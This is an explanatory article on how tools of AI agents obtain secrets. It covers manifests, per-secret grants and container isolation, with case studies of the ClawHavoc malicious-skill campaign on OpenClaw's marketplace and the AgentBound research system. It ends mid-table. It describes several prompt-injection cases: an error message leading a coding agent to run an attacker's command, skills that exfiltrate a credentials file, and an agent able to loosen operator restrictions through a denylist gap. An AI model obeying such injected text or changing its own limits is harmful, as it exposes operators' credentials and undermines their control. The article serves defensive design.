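# Access to secrets for AI agent tools: manifests, per-secret grants and operator approval

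## Secrets, grants and ambient credentials

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, which are functions that do things like search a mailbox, fetch a forecast, change a file in a code repository or issue a refund. Many of these tools work through an outside service that requires proof that the caller may use it. The proof is usually a secret, such as an API key, token, password or private key. Someone needs to decide which tools can use which secrets, but commonly nobody really does, because all the secrets are stored in one place that every tool can read.

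The alternative is the per-secret grant, which permits one tool to use one named secret. A tool arrives with a manifest, a file that declares what the tool needs. The operator (the person or organisation that runs the agent) approves or refuses each secret listed there, and the runtime (the trusted program that runs the agent and starts its tools) enforces that decision. The choice matters more as operators install more code they did not write. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is a standard through which programs called MCP servers offer tools to agents.

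### From a request to an authenticated call

When a user asks an assistant to file a bug report on GitHub, the code-hosting service, the runtime has already given the model a description of each tool. The model writes a structured call with a tool's name and arguments such as the repository and the title. This call is only text until the runtime executes it by starting the tool's code and passing it the arguments. The code fetches a GitHub token from wherever it is stored, attaches it to a web request and sends the request to GitHub, which checks the token and creates the report. The tool's output then goes into the model's context, the text that the model reads before it writes its next step.

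At no point does the model need to see the token. It needs only the name of a tool that has access to one.

GitHub tokens, like most API keys, are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds them, without further proof of identity. *Protecting secrets*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, compares an API token to an access badge, which opens the door for the lab member or anyone else who picks it up. GitHub receives the same valid request whether it comes from the bug-report tool, another tool that read the same token, or a stranger. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorization, which determines whether that caller may take a particular action. An agent can therefore hold a valid token without being authorized to use it for a given request.

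### Where the secret sits and who can read it

Secrets are most commonly kept in environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts, and otherwise usually in files. By default, a program passes its whole environment to every program it starts, so a runtime with six keys in its environment passes all six to each tool. According to the documentation of Condukt, a framework for building agents in the Elixir programming language, command-line agents such as Claude Code and Aider read credentials from environment variables, configuration files and `.env` files, which are plain-text lists of variables. A developer can restrict such a file to its owner, but UT Austin points out that the agent and every other process under the same user account can still read it.

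A keychain is the operating system's encrypted store. It keeps the plain value off the disk. Some systems release an item only to one particular program, while others release it to anything that runs while the user has the keychain unlocked. A vault is a separate service that releases a secret to a client with the right credentials. It protects the value in storage, but the client then has to put the value somewhere. For example, Condukt can take a reference to an item in the password manager 1Password, look up the value when a session starts, and pass it to tools as an environment variable. The secret is then exposed for the length of the session in the most common place to keep one, the environment.

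Secrets also end up in the model's context, usually by accident. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts for agents, from one marketplace. It found credential leaks in 520 of them and attributed 437 of those to carelessness. Printed output accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in those 437 skills. A developer leaves in a line that prints a token for debugging, and the agent framework captures everything the script prints and adds it to the model's context, where a request to show the output is enough to retrieve the token. The token can then spread to conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages, according to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026).

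Condukt searches tool output for the exact value of each secret and blanks out any match before the model reads the output, so it would miss an encoded or split-up copy. The documentation calls redaction "a safety layer, not a permission model", since a tool that receives a token can still use it.

An ambient credential is a secret that any code in the same environment can use without anyone having granted it access. Chen and colleagues describe how skills get this kind of access. They report that many frameworks run skills directly on the user's machine, and that an installed skill can reach everything the host process can.

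### Least privilege

The standard objection to ambient credentials is that they violate least privilege, one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error, reduces interference between privileged programs, and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. For secrets, the last reason may be the most underrated. If a payment key leaks and only one tool could read it, investigators can start with that tool.

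Under their related principle of fail-safe defaults, access should be denied by default, and the system should identify the conditions that permit it. Mistakes happen whether the default is to deny or allow access, but they are easier to notice when the default is to deny. A tool that lacks a secret it needs breaks the first time anyone runs it, while a tool with secrets it doesn't need still works, so the mistake goes unnoticed.

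### The confused deputy

Least privilege limits a program's authority but doesn't determine on whose behalf the program uses it, which is the harder problem for agents.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory. To let it write that file, the staff gave it a licence to write any file in the directory, which also held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open the file because of its licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

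Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler drawing authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, with no way to specify which to use for which file. He did not blame the code that wrote the output, which was correct when its programmers wrote it. A program is a confused deputy when someone gets it to use its legitimate authority for them, and they lack that authority themselves. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two authorities, and soon found that some applications needed more than two.

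An agent with a mail token is in the compiler's position, and it also has to deal with the fact that anyone who can get text in front of the model can try to give it orders. Prompt injection is text in a document, web page or tool result that the model follows as if it were an instruction. UT Austin describes a case from June 2026 in which researchers asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to get a newly downloaded project running. Setup failed with an ordinary-looking error message that recommended a command. The agent ran the command, which fetched and executed text that the attacker controlled. This gave the attacker a shell with the developer's rights, and so access to every credential the developer's account could read.

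David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that better models can fix this. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he argues that a language model has no internal division between instructions and data and only predicts the next token. A programmer can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to limit what the system can do by means outside the model. He judges, but has not proved, that a complete fix is impossible, and his advice holds even if he is too pessimistic. A per-secret grant is one such limit. It keeps the weather tool from getting the mail token, but it doesn't stop the mail tool from using its own properly granted token to send a message that an attacker dictated.

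### Capabilities and permission labels

Hardy's own remedy was the capability, which in the strict sense is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and authorises its use. Saltzer and Schroeder define it as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter's right to the object it names. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) takes the idea from earlier work by Dennis and Van Horn, whose 1966 design gave each computation a list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to one object, such as a segment of memory, and recorded whether the computation could read, write or execute it. A program referred to an object by its entry's position in the list, so it could not even request an object that had no entry.

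Unix file descriptors, the small numbers a program uses to refer to its open files, work in a similar way. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy* explains that a process cannot gain access to a new file by guessing a number. It has to inherit the descriptor or receive it from another process. Under such a scheme, the Tymshare compiler would hold a reference to the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no reference to pass, and so could not trick the compiler into writing to that file.

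Holders can also weaken a capability before passing it on. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats this as the central insight of the capability tradition and names the macaroon as the most closely related credential. A macaroon is a bearer credential that a holder can add restrictions to, but nobody can expand the authority it grants.

Agent platforms also use the word "capability" for something much weaker, a permission label such as `network` or `secrets` in a manifest. Anyone can add the label to any manifest, and it has no effect until a program reads it and blocks the tools that lack it. Without that check, a tool lacking the label can do whatever the surrounding environment allows, whereas in a strict capability system, a tool that never received a reference to a resource still has no way to use it.

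An ordinary API key falls between the two. Like a ticket, it works for whoever holds it. But it usually gives access to a whole account, and the caller names the repository or mailbox in a separate field, which the model fills in when the caller is an agent. The name is therefore separate from the authority, as it was in the compiler.

### Declaring, granting, resolving, using

Four things have to happen between "this tool needs a key" and an authenticated request, and people often describe them as one:

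1. The manifest declares a need: the weather tool wants a secret called `WEATHER_API_KEY`.
2. The operator grants it, or refuses.
3. The runtime resolves the name to a value, by reading a file or asking a vault.
4. The tool uses the value, either by reading it or by having the runtime add it to the outgoing request (credential injection).

Each step can fail even when the others succeed. Kenney and colleagues, who work at Corvic AI and were testing the company's own vault, connected it to FRED, an economic data service. The connection was in place and the vault held the key, but the vault was set to send the key in a request header, and FRED expects it in the URL. The request failed without leaking anything.

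In Condukt, the developer declares and grants a secret in a single line of trusted code, which ties a name such as `GH_TOKEN` to an item in 1Password. The framework resolves the secret separately, at session start, and can log the names of the secrets, without their values, each time a tool receives them. The grant applies to the whole session, so a shell tool and a tool that runs one fixed command receive the same secrets, regardless of what each needs.

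The declaration by itself grants nothing and enforces nothing, though people mistake it for protection more easily than any other step. A manifest can request more access than the tool needs, and it can be false. One skill that Chen and colleagues found, `weather-data-fetcher`, was described as fetching weather forecasts, but its code read the user's credential file and sent the contents to an address the attacker controlled. The description didn't prevent this because no program compared it with what the code did.

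Declarations are still useful because a skill's behaviour can be checked against them. The same researchers found 1,099 skills that regularly transmitted credentials in normal use and exposed no more under attack. Three reviewers compared each skill's stated purpose with its behaviour and cleared 907 because the skill had declared the transmission and needed it. But the reviewers examined one skill at a time, after the fact, and a runtime has to refuse the access while the tool is running.

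### Twenty-four pairs against five

An example assistant has four tools and six secrets. The weather, mail and repository tools need one secret each, and the billing tool needs two, one for payments and one for invoices. The sixth is the key for the model provider, which the runtime uses to call the model. No tool needs it.

| | Weather key | Mail token | Repository token | Payment key | Invoice key | Model provider's key |
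|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather tool | needs | – | – | – | – | – |
| Mail tool | – | needs | – | – | – | – |
| Repository tool | – | – | needs | – | – | – |
| Billing tool | – | – | – | needs | needs | – |

A shared environment gives every tool access to every secret, which makes 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of tool and secret. Per-secret grants allow only 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 5 of these pairs, and the other 19 serve no purpose for the operator. Adding a fifth tool with one new secret widens the gap, to 5 × 7 = 35 pairs in the shared environment and 6 with grants.

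If an attacker controls the weather tool, as in the skill above, the shared environment gives them access to all six secrets, including the model provider's key. With per-secret grants, they can access only the secret used to get weather forecasts.

The figure of five holds only if the tools are isolated from one another. If all four run under one user account with their secrets in ordinary files, the weather tool can open the billing tool's file, and the grants state what each tool should read without enforcing it. UT Austin encountered this limit in a smaller version of the same idea. They replace one file of three keys with one encrypted file per service, so that a PDF converter receives only the key it needs, and they call the result "a guardrail, not a boundary" against code that can read the decryption key.

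The count also covers only direct access. A compromised weather tool can return a forecast that contains an instruction, and the model may respond by calling the mail tool, which has legitimate access to the mail token.

### The parts of a grant

A full grant for the weather tool names the tool, the secret, the destination (the network address to which the secret may go), the action and the duration. Proposals in the literature include different fields. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes that each authorisation name the resource, the operation, limits on values, an expiry date, whether the holder may pass it on, and what approval it requires. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* uses a signed record of the tool, the permitted arguments, the kind of operation (read, write or execute) and a time limit, which the system checks before each call. That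 record has no field for a secret, so it controls which calls the agent may make but not which credentials the tool's code picks up once it is running.

If the grant names no tool, every tool in the session shares the secret, as in Condukt. Naming a tool may still allow too much, because the tool can change after the grant. *SchemaCaps* (2026) addresses updates that widen what a call can do while staying compatible with the old version. It stores a cryptographic digest of the tool's input format at the time of the grant, and treats any argument missing from the client's own list as carrying authority. It does not detect new behaviour if the input format stays the same.

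A grant that names the tool but no specific secret, such as "may read the vault", once again gives any tool that holds it access to all six keys.

Restricting the destination would have stopped the malicious weather skill from posting credentials to its owner, provided that the skill could not read the value and send it by some other route. Kenney and colleagues tested this with a GitHub connection attached. Their sandboxed code made an authenticated request to GitHub without holding the token. Echo services, which send back whatever they receive, did not return the token, and an unrelated service rejected a request for lack of credentials. All 16 probes met expectations, which is encouraging, but the test was small and came from the vendor. It did not cover redirects or a compromised destination. Code could also send data to an attacker through a permitted destination, since the attacker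 may well have a GitHub account too.

If a grant leaves out the action, the tool can do whatever the token allows at the service. Storing the token more securely barely reduces this risk. Kenney and colleagues estimated that their vault cut the risk from secrets pasted into prompts from 25 to 4, on a scale where 25 is worst, but cut the risk from overly powerful connections only from 20 to 15. These scores are their own, but the reasoning is sound, because a token that can delete a repository can still delete it after someone moves the token to a vault. To limit the tool, the operator has to get a narrower token from the service or have the runtime inspect each request.

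Without a set duration, a grant remains active after the task ends. Ending the grant stops the runtime from supplying the secret again, but it doesn't invalidate the secret. A tool that has already read a bearer credential can keep a copy, which works until the issuer revokes the credential. After developers removed hardcoded credentials from 107 repositories, Chen and colleagues still found the same credentials in more than 50 independent copies of the code. Withdrawing access while a tool is running can also cause problems. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that, with files, immediate withdrawal can severely disrupt the user, but waiting until the user has finished may be unacceptable.

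They also raised a question that none of the five parts covers. To find out whether a user called O'Hara can read a file, one has to check his current access, whether he can change the access rules, and whether he can change who may change them. If an agent's grants are stored in a configuration file that one of its own tools can edit, an injected instruction can make the agent add a line that grants the weather tool a second secret.

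## OpenClaw: skills that could read a shared credentials file

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, calendars, chat accounts and code repositories. Its developers first called it ClawdBot and then Moltbot, so some early file paths contain `clawdbot`. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the assistant can run any shell command, read and write files, use the network and send messages on the channels it has access to. It needs many secrets to do this, and in early 2026 OpenClaw kept them in a plain text file that any installed skill could read. By the end of January, attackers were publishing malicious skills for it.

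### Skills, plugins and the credentials file

An OpenClaw skill is mostly text. On ClawHub, the project's marketplace, it comes as a ZIP archive containing a `SKILL.md` file, in which the author explains to the model how to do something, such as summarise a YouTube video. The archive may also contain scripts. The text goes into the model's context, and the model then runs whatever scripts or shell commands the text specifies.

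A plugin is program code. Under OpenClaw's security policy, plugins are loaded into OpenClaw's runtime process, the Gateway, and can have the same operating-system rights as the Gateway. Every native plugin must ship a manifest, `openclaw.plugin.json`, which the Gateway reads before it runs any of the plugin's code. OpenClaw's *Plugin manifest* describes how the manifest can also list directories of skills, so one package may contain both a plugin and skills.

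The credentials file was `~/.clawdbot/.env`, in the user's home directory. Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese antivirus company, reports in *ClawHavoc* (2026) that the file held the configuration for paid AI services such as Claude and OpenAI. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* describes one flat file with a token or key for each connected service, including Gmail, GitHub and Slack, and adds that keys users had deleted survived in backup copies. Auth0 sells a competing way to store these tokens, so its account needs some care, but its basic description matches the others.

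A skill could read this file without an exploit because the file belonged to the user's account, and the agent ran the skill's commands under that account. By default, OpenClaw doesn't ask a single trusted user to approve commands on the host, which its maintainers describe as intentional. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, concludes that installing a skill gives the skill complete control over the agent's identity, because OpenClaw doesn't isolate the skill's logic from the agent's authority.

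### What the malicious skills did

Antiy CERT dates the first malicious skill to 27 January 2026. The skill posed as a trading bot for the prediction market Polymarket. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account. To publish a skill, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a publisher needed only a `SKILL.md` file and an account more than a week old.

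The security company Koi disclosed the campaign on 1 February and named it ClawHavoc. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov and an OpenClaw agent had audited all 2,857 skills on the marketplace, and Yomtov checked every finding. They found 341 malicious skills. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) attributes 335 of them to one campaign that used nearly identical tactics.

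Each of these 335 skills had professional-looking documentation with a "Prerequisites" section that told the user to install a helper program. Windows users downloaded a ZIP archive containing a trojan that logged keystrokes. The archive was password-protected, which kept antivirus scanners from reading its contents. Mac users pasted a command into the terminal that downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals keychain passwords, browser data, SSH keys, shell history, chat logs, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Antiy CERT found that it also shows a fake dialog box asking for the system password.

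The malicious part of a skill may be just a paragraph of instructions, so a scanner that looks only at code can miss it. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) therefore argues that analysis of skills must also cover intent, disclosure, authority and data movement.

Koi's other six skills worked differently:

- Three told users to install a fake authentication tool.
- Two contained working code for searching Polymarket, with a line buried in it that gave the attacker a remote shell whenever someone ran a search.
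- One, `rankaj`, posed as a weather tool, read `~/.clawdbot/.env` and posted the contents to a web address.

So only one of the 341 skills was built simply to read the shared credentials file and send it away. Koi's breakdown doesn't support Auth0's claim that the file was the primary target of nearly all of them, or the account in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, which says the campaign's skills directed agents to find and transmit credentials. The trojan could still take the file, since Koi notes that it could capture everything the agent had access to, but it ran as a program that the user had installed.

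Per-secret grants would have stopped `rankaj`, as long as the runtime also kept the skill from opening the shared credentials file. They would have limited the two backdoored skills if each had run in a sandbox with only its own secrets. But they would have done little about the 338 fake installers when users ran these themselves, because the malware did not go through the runtime. Moving the keys to the system keychain wouldn't have been enough either, since Atomic Stealer steals the keychain's contents too. The keys would have had to be stored somewhere that a program running under the user's account could not reach, such as another machine.

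*MalSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark built partly from real malicious skills, shows a similar pattern in a larger set. Of its 703 samples from ClawHub, 607 (86.3%) put a fake prerequisite before a harmless-looking task. Only 33 are classed as credential theft and 18 as data exfiltration. The sample mostly reflects a few large campaigns, so it is a poor guide to what the next attacker will try. Reading one file and posting it to a web address takes a few lines of code, and `rankaj` showed that it worked.

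### Why the counts differ

Other teams' counts of malicious skills on ClawHub range from 49 to 1,184. They include counts from Antiy CERT, *MalSkillBench* and *ClawdPwned*, an audit against a standard list of security risks for language models. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) also counted them, using an automated scanner and then checking flagged skills by hand.

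| Count | What it covers | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | All skills then on ClawHub | 341 of 2,857 (12%) |
| Antiy CERT, 5 February | Packages in ClawHub's whole history, including removed ones | 1,184 |
| Koi, 16 February | Continued scanning as the marketplace grew | 824 of over 10,700 (under 8%) |
| *MalSkillBench* | Samples collected from public ClawHub repositories | 703 |
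| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | Cases confirmed by hand, with copies counted separately | 76 |
| *ClawdPwned* | Skills judged likely to be malicious | 49 of 2,556 (2%) |

The counts differ mostly because each team chose to count different things. Antiy CERT's count of 1,184 packages includes some that ClawHub had already removed, and two accounts had published 1,067 of the 1,184. The figure of 76 is low because the researchers didn't have time to review everything their scanner flagged, and they warn that it is not a total.

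Timing probably explains much of the remaining difference between the counts. Attackers published 386 malicious skills on one day in a marketplace of fewer than 3,000, so an audit a day earlier might have found only a handful. Percentages are even less stable than counts. Unit 42 cites an estimate by Bitdefender, another security company, that about 17% of skills were malicious in the first few weeks, and Auth0 gives roughly 20% for the period when Koi's own figures work out to under 8%. ClawHub had grown to nearly 50,000 skills by April, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026).

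These are counts of packages, not victims. Antiy CERT found 60 malicious packages still available on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads in total, but the attackers had inflated download numbers to make their skills look popular.

ClawHub's operators removed most of the malicious skills and added a button for reporting skills. ClawHub automatically hides any skill that three different users report. Antiy CERT considers this necessary but far from sufficient. Users can report a malicious skill only after someone has installed it or at least read it closely.

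### Secret references

By 26 February, OpenClaw's *Secrets management* (2026) described a way to keep keys out of the configuration files. The operator replaces the key with a reference called a SecretRef, which has fields for the kind of source, the name of a provider, and an identifier such as `OPENAI_API_KEY`. The source can be an environment variable, a file, or a helper program that fetches the value from a store such as 1Password or Vault.

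The Gateway looks up every active secret reference when it starts, and it doesn't start if any lookup fails. It keeps the values in memory and uses them for each request, so an outage at the password store doesn't interrupt work in progress. When the operator reloads the secrets, the Gateway replaces the whole set at once. If anything fails, it generally keeps the old set.

After a complete migration, a skill like `rankaj` would find no keys in the old file. Migration is optional for each credential, though, and plaintext values still work. OpenClaw's maintainers list four kinds of file where old keys may remain and provide an audit command that looks for them. They also exclude from migration any credentials that change while the agent runs, such as the tokens used to renew a login, and advise operators to protect these with isolation or an external proxy.

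OpenClaw's maintainers acknowledge that secret references are "not a process-isolation boundary". For example, one of their sample configurations takes secrets from `~/.openclaw/secrets.json`. The Gateway checks the file's owner and permissions, but an agent that runs shell commands under the same account can presumably still open it, so this only moves the keys from one readable file to another. A reference to an environment variable has a similar weakness, because the value remains in the environment of the Gateway's process, and plugins run inside that process.

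### What a plugin's manifest declares

A plugin's manifest can mention secrets in several ways, but none of them is a per-secret grant, and declaring one secret doesn't stop the plugin from reading another. The `secretInputs` field lists the settings in the plugin's own configuration that hold secrets. The Gateway uses this list to look up references, audit for plaintext and hide the values on its settings page. The manifest can also name the environment variables that usually hold a service's key, such as `OPENROUTER_API_KEY`, so that the Gateway can offer the right options during setup.

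Another field, `secretProviderIntegrations`, covers plugins that supply secrets to the rest of the system, for example from a team's password store. OpenClaw's *Manifest config and secret fields* sets out the steps:

1. The plugin's author declares a preset in the manifest, with a script that fetches secrets.
2. The operator selects the preset, and OpenClaw records in its configuration which plugin owns it.
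3. At each startup or reload, the Gateway checks that the plugin is still installed and active, and only then prepares the script to run.

The Gateway accepts only a script inside the plugin's own directory, and it ignores any list of trusted directories in the manifest. If the operator disables or removes the plugin, the Gateway withdraws the provider, and references that depend on it stop working.

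When a secret's provider is unavailable, the manifest's classification of the setting that uses the secret determines whether the value already in memory stays in use. If the setting is marked `capability`, the feature that needs the secret fails, so an outdated credential never stays active. A setting marked `route` may keep its last working value as long as the plugin's configuration and the provider's definition stay the same. In both cases, an operator who removes a plugin they suspect still has to replace every key it could have read.

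The Gateway enforces this withdrawal, which controls where secrets come from. An operator can't use it to let the weather plugin read one key but not the others.

### What OpenClaw enforces and what it trusts

OpenClaw's *docs(security): clarify trusted plugin boundary* gives an installed plugin the same trust as local code, and treats reading environment variables, reading files and running commands as expected behaviour. Anyone who reports a vulnerability must show that a plugin got past a boundary, for example by loading without authentication, so a report that an operator-installed plugin steals keys does not qualify. GitLab's *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary* (2026) records an advisory from 3 March that clarifies the same point for plugins that run commands.

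This position is defensible. OpenClaw is meant for one operator or a team whose members trust each other, and most desktop programs can also read their user's files. Code loaded into the Gateway's process could access the Gateway's memory anyway, so restrictions on it would be hard to enforce. The maintainers recommend sandboxing and, where people don't trust each other, separate Gateways under separate user accounts.

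The weak point is installation, when the operator makes one decision that covers every secret on the machine, even if they only want a YouTube summariser. The ClawHavoc attack worked because people made this decision about strangers' packages and relied on documentation the attackers had written.

OpenClaw's maintainers do not trust the model. They tell operators to assume that someone can manipulate it and to limit the damage in advance. An operator's restrictions therefore have to hold even when an agent tries to change them. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), an advisory in a public vulnerability database, describes how this protection failed. An agent can ask the Gateway to change its configuration. The Gateway checked these requests against a denylist of changes to refuse, so an agent could change any setting missing from the list, even one the operator relied on as a restriction.

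Version 2026.4.23 replaced the denylist with an allowlist. The Gateway now lets the agent change only a few prompt and model settings, and the settings that control whether it waits for a mention before replying. The maintainers rated the problem as high severity, even though only the owner could reach the affected commands, because the model acting on the owner's behalf is not trusted. The fix applies only to requests that go through the Gateway. An agent that can also run unrestricted shell commands under the same account could probably edit the configuration file directly, so the operator still needs a sandbox or file permissions to prevent this.

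Skills don't fit neatly into this division. A skill's text influences the model, which OpenClaw treats as untrusted, but the commands the model then runs have the user's full rights unless the operator has set up a sandbox.

### How common the arrangement is

OpenClaw's storage was not unusual. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) reports that most MCP servers get their credentials from command-line arguments or environment variables, often filled in from a configuration file that the host application manages. Trail of Bits found this in the official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab.

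The most widely quoted figures come from the security company Astrix. For *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025) used a language model to read the README files of 5,205 code repositories. He reports that 88% of the servers require credentials and 53% rely on static ones, which are long-lived API keys and access tokens that people rarely replace. Only 8.5% use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Of the API keys, 79% reach the server through environment variables.

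These figures are rough. The model read documentation, not code, and couldn't classify the credentials of another 26.4% of servers. About 30% of the downloaded repositories were not real MCP servers, so the percentages are probably based on fewer than 4,000 servers, with popular ones overrepresented. Still, among the servers the model could classify, static credentials outnumbered OAuth by about six to one, and these errors are unlikely to reverse that.

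The 79% figure describes how API keys are delivered, not which other programs can read them. An operator can start each MCP server as a separate process with only its own key in its environment, which is close to a per-secret grant. OpenClaw's configuration allows this. In one of its examples, the entry for a GitHub server names a single token, and the Gateway looks up the value before starting that server. The separation is lost if the host also passes on its full environment or if the server can read the host's configuration file.

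With the study, Astrix released a tool that fetches a secret from a vault and starts the server with that secret in its environment. Skverer acknowledges that the tool does not narrow an overly broad key's permissions.

The best measurement of skills from 2026 is the study by Chen and colleagues described earlier, which sampled the SkillsMP marketplace. The researchers ran suspect skills with fake credentials and classed 83 as malicious, about 0.5% of the sample and far below the early figures for ClawHub. Among the skills that were careless rather than malicious, 107 had credentials written directly into their code or documentation, and about 72% of these showed signs that the developer had used an AI coding assistant.

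The two marketplaces were partly connected, however. One malicious skill in the sample, `bybit-trading`, fetched its payload from a server address that Koi had traced in the ClawHavoc campaign. After the maintainers banned the publisher, a search by name found four remaining copies. Chen and colleagues also traced one malicious payload to 330 files in 70 repositories, under 15 skill names.

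## AgentBound: manifests for 296 MCP servers

OpenClaw's plugin manifests list secrets but don't limit who can read them. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system of the same name, built mainly at the University of St. Gallen, that restricts an MCP server to what its manifest lists and the user approves. It runs the server in a container, an isolated environment with its own files, variables and network rules. The manifest format is called AgentManifest, and AgentBox, the part of the runtime that enforces it, uses the container software Docker.

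### A vocabulary adapted from Android

Every Android app has a manifest that lists the permissions it needs, such as internet or camera access. Bühler and colleagues started from Android's permissions because they are mature and detailed. They collected 16 uses of AI agents from 11 papers, matched each to Android permissions, and compared the result with the permission system in macOS. They dropped permissions that make sense only on a phone, such as body sensors, and merged others, such as precise and approximate location.

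The resulting vocabulary has 18 labels, including `mcp.ac.filesystem.read` for reading files, `mcp.ac.network.client` for outgoing connections and `mcp.ac.system.exec` for running commands. Bühler and colleagues call these labels capabilities, in the loose sense of the word. The most important label for secrets is `mcp.ac.system.env.read`, which covers reading environment variables. The researchers added it at the end, along with labels for managing processes and using the clipboard, rather than taking it from Android or the 11 papers. They did so because desktop programs need these things and the system denies everything by default.

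To check that their vocabulary wasn't missing any permissions, Bühler and colleagues had a language model write manifests for 296 popular servers twice, once with their own labels and once with Android's. A few of the Android manifests included permissions that the new vocabulary lacks, such as reading text messages. These were errors, because those servers use shell commands, which already have a label, to control a phone attached to the computer. Bühler and colleagues conclude that their vocabulary is complete. It probably is for broad categories, but completeness is easy to achieve when one label covers the whole environment.

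AgentBound resembles Android more in its vocabulary than in its underlying platform. As *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) explains, Android itself checks permissions when an app reaches a protected resource, whereas each MCP server has to implement its own authorization. AgentBox's container substitutes for the system layer that MCP lacks.

### One variable, from the manifest to the container

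A sample manifest in *AgentBound*, for a server that fetches web pages, is very short:

```json
{
  "description": "MCP server allows fetching content from arbitrary websites.",
  "capabilities": ["mcp.ac.network.client"]
}
```

A weather server that needs an API key would also list `mcp.ac.system.env.read`. At this stage, the manifest does not have to include the variable's name or the weather service's address.

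When the agent first launches the server, each general label has to become a concrete permission: a directory with read-only or read-write access, an exact web address, or a named variable such as `WEATHER_API_KEY`. The user approves these in consent dialogs. AgentBox then sets the approved variable inside the server's container, where the server's code reads it as usual, so the server's author doesn't have to change anything. The container's environment doesn't include the operator's mail token or payment key. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) also recommends starting with containers that inherit no credentials or environment variables from the host.

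If an agent requests an environment variable on behalf of the web-fetching server, whose manifest lacks the `env.read` label, AgentBox aborts the execution without asking the user. Access requires both a declaration and consent, so users can approve only what the manifest declares. If AgentBox showed a dialog instead, the manifest would no longer limit access, and an agent following an injected instruction could get any secret if a hurried user approved the request.

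By contrast, if code already running in the container looks for a variable that nobody granted, it should not find it, and the server presumably reports a missing key.

Manifest authors can include fixed permissions, such as the address of the one API a server uses, and the agent's developer can import them. Permissions that vary, such as the working directory, need consent on every run.

### What the container adds

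As with OpenClaw, an operator doesn't need a container to give one variable to one MCP server. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, servers that a client launches on the same machine inherit only a limited subset of the client's environment variables, and the operator supplies any others in the client's configuration. A server could also read a key from a file, such as that configuration, and the container guards against this too.

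Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, tested this route. They inferred which files each tool needed, planted fake credentials elsewhere on the disk, and called the tools with arguments pointing to them. In Anthropic's Git server, for example, the `git_add` tool accepted a file from outside the repository, and a later request for the changes returned its contents. They confirmed 150 vulnerable cases, counting a case as confirmed only if a sandbox stopped the attack and still allowed normal use. The sandbox's 100% success rate therefore follows from the method, but the result does show at least 150 cases where such a sandbox would help without breaking the tool.

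AgentBox's network rules are less specific than its consent dialog. The user approves a web address, but AgentBox converts the host name to IP addresses at start-up and configures the container's firewall to allow those. The firewall therefore can't limit access to one account on a site, or allow one site while blocking another that shares its IP address.

AgentBox installs the server's package from a public registry (npm or PyPI) inside the container before it applies the network restrictions. Packages can run their own scripts during installation, so if the container already holds the granted variable, a malicious script could send it anywhere.

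AgentBox covers only MCP servers. An agent's built-in shell tool runs outside these containers and keeps whatever access the agent has.

### Generating 296 manifests

Few developers will write a manifest for a system with no users yet, so Bühler and colleagues built a generator. They selected the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars from PulseMCP, a directory of about 6,000, and were able to download 296 intact. For each server, GPT-5 mini read the code and documentation and wrote five draft manifests, with a reason for every label. GPT-5 then merged the drafts, and a validation step rejected any label outside the vocabulary. Generating all the manifests, including the Android versions, cost $99.25, or about 17 cents each.

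Of the 296 manifests, 83.1% included permission for outgoing network access, 79.6% for reading environment variables, 74.1% for reading files and 49.3% for writing them. Other permissions were rare. The permission to read environment variables also covers harmless settings such as `PATH`, the list of directories in which a system looks for programs, so the 79.6% is not the share of servers that need a secret.

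A manifest generated from source code lists the permissions the code uses, which may include some it shouldn't have. If a weather server steals keys from the environment, an accurate generator would list `env.read`, and the manifest would then permit the theft. The method suits honest authors who want a first draft, but somebody still has to check why anyone else's code needs each permission.

### How accurate the manifests were

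Bühler and colleagues opened a GitHub issue for each of the top 96 servers, asking the developers whether the generated manifest was correct and complete.

| Developers' response | Share | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 74% | 71 |
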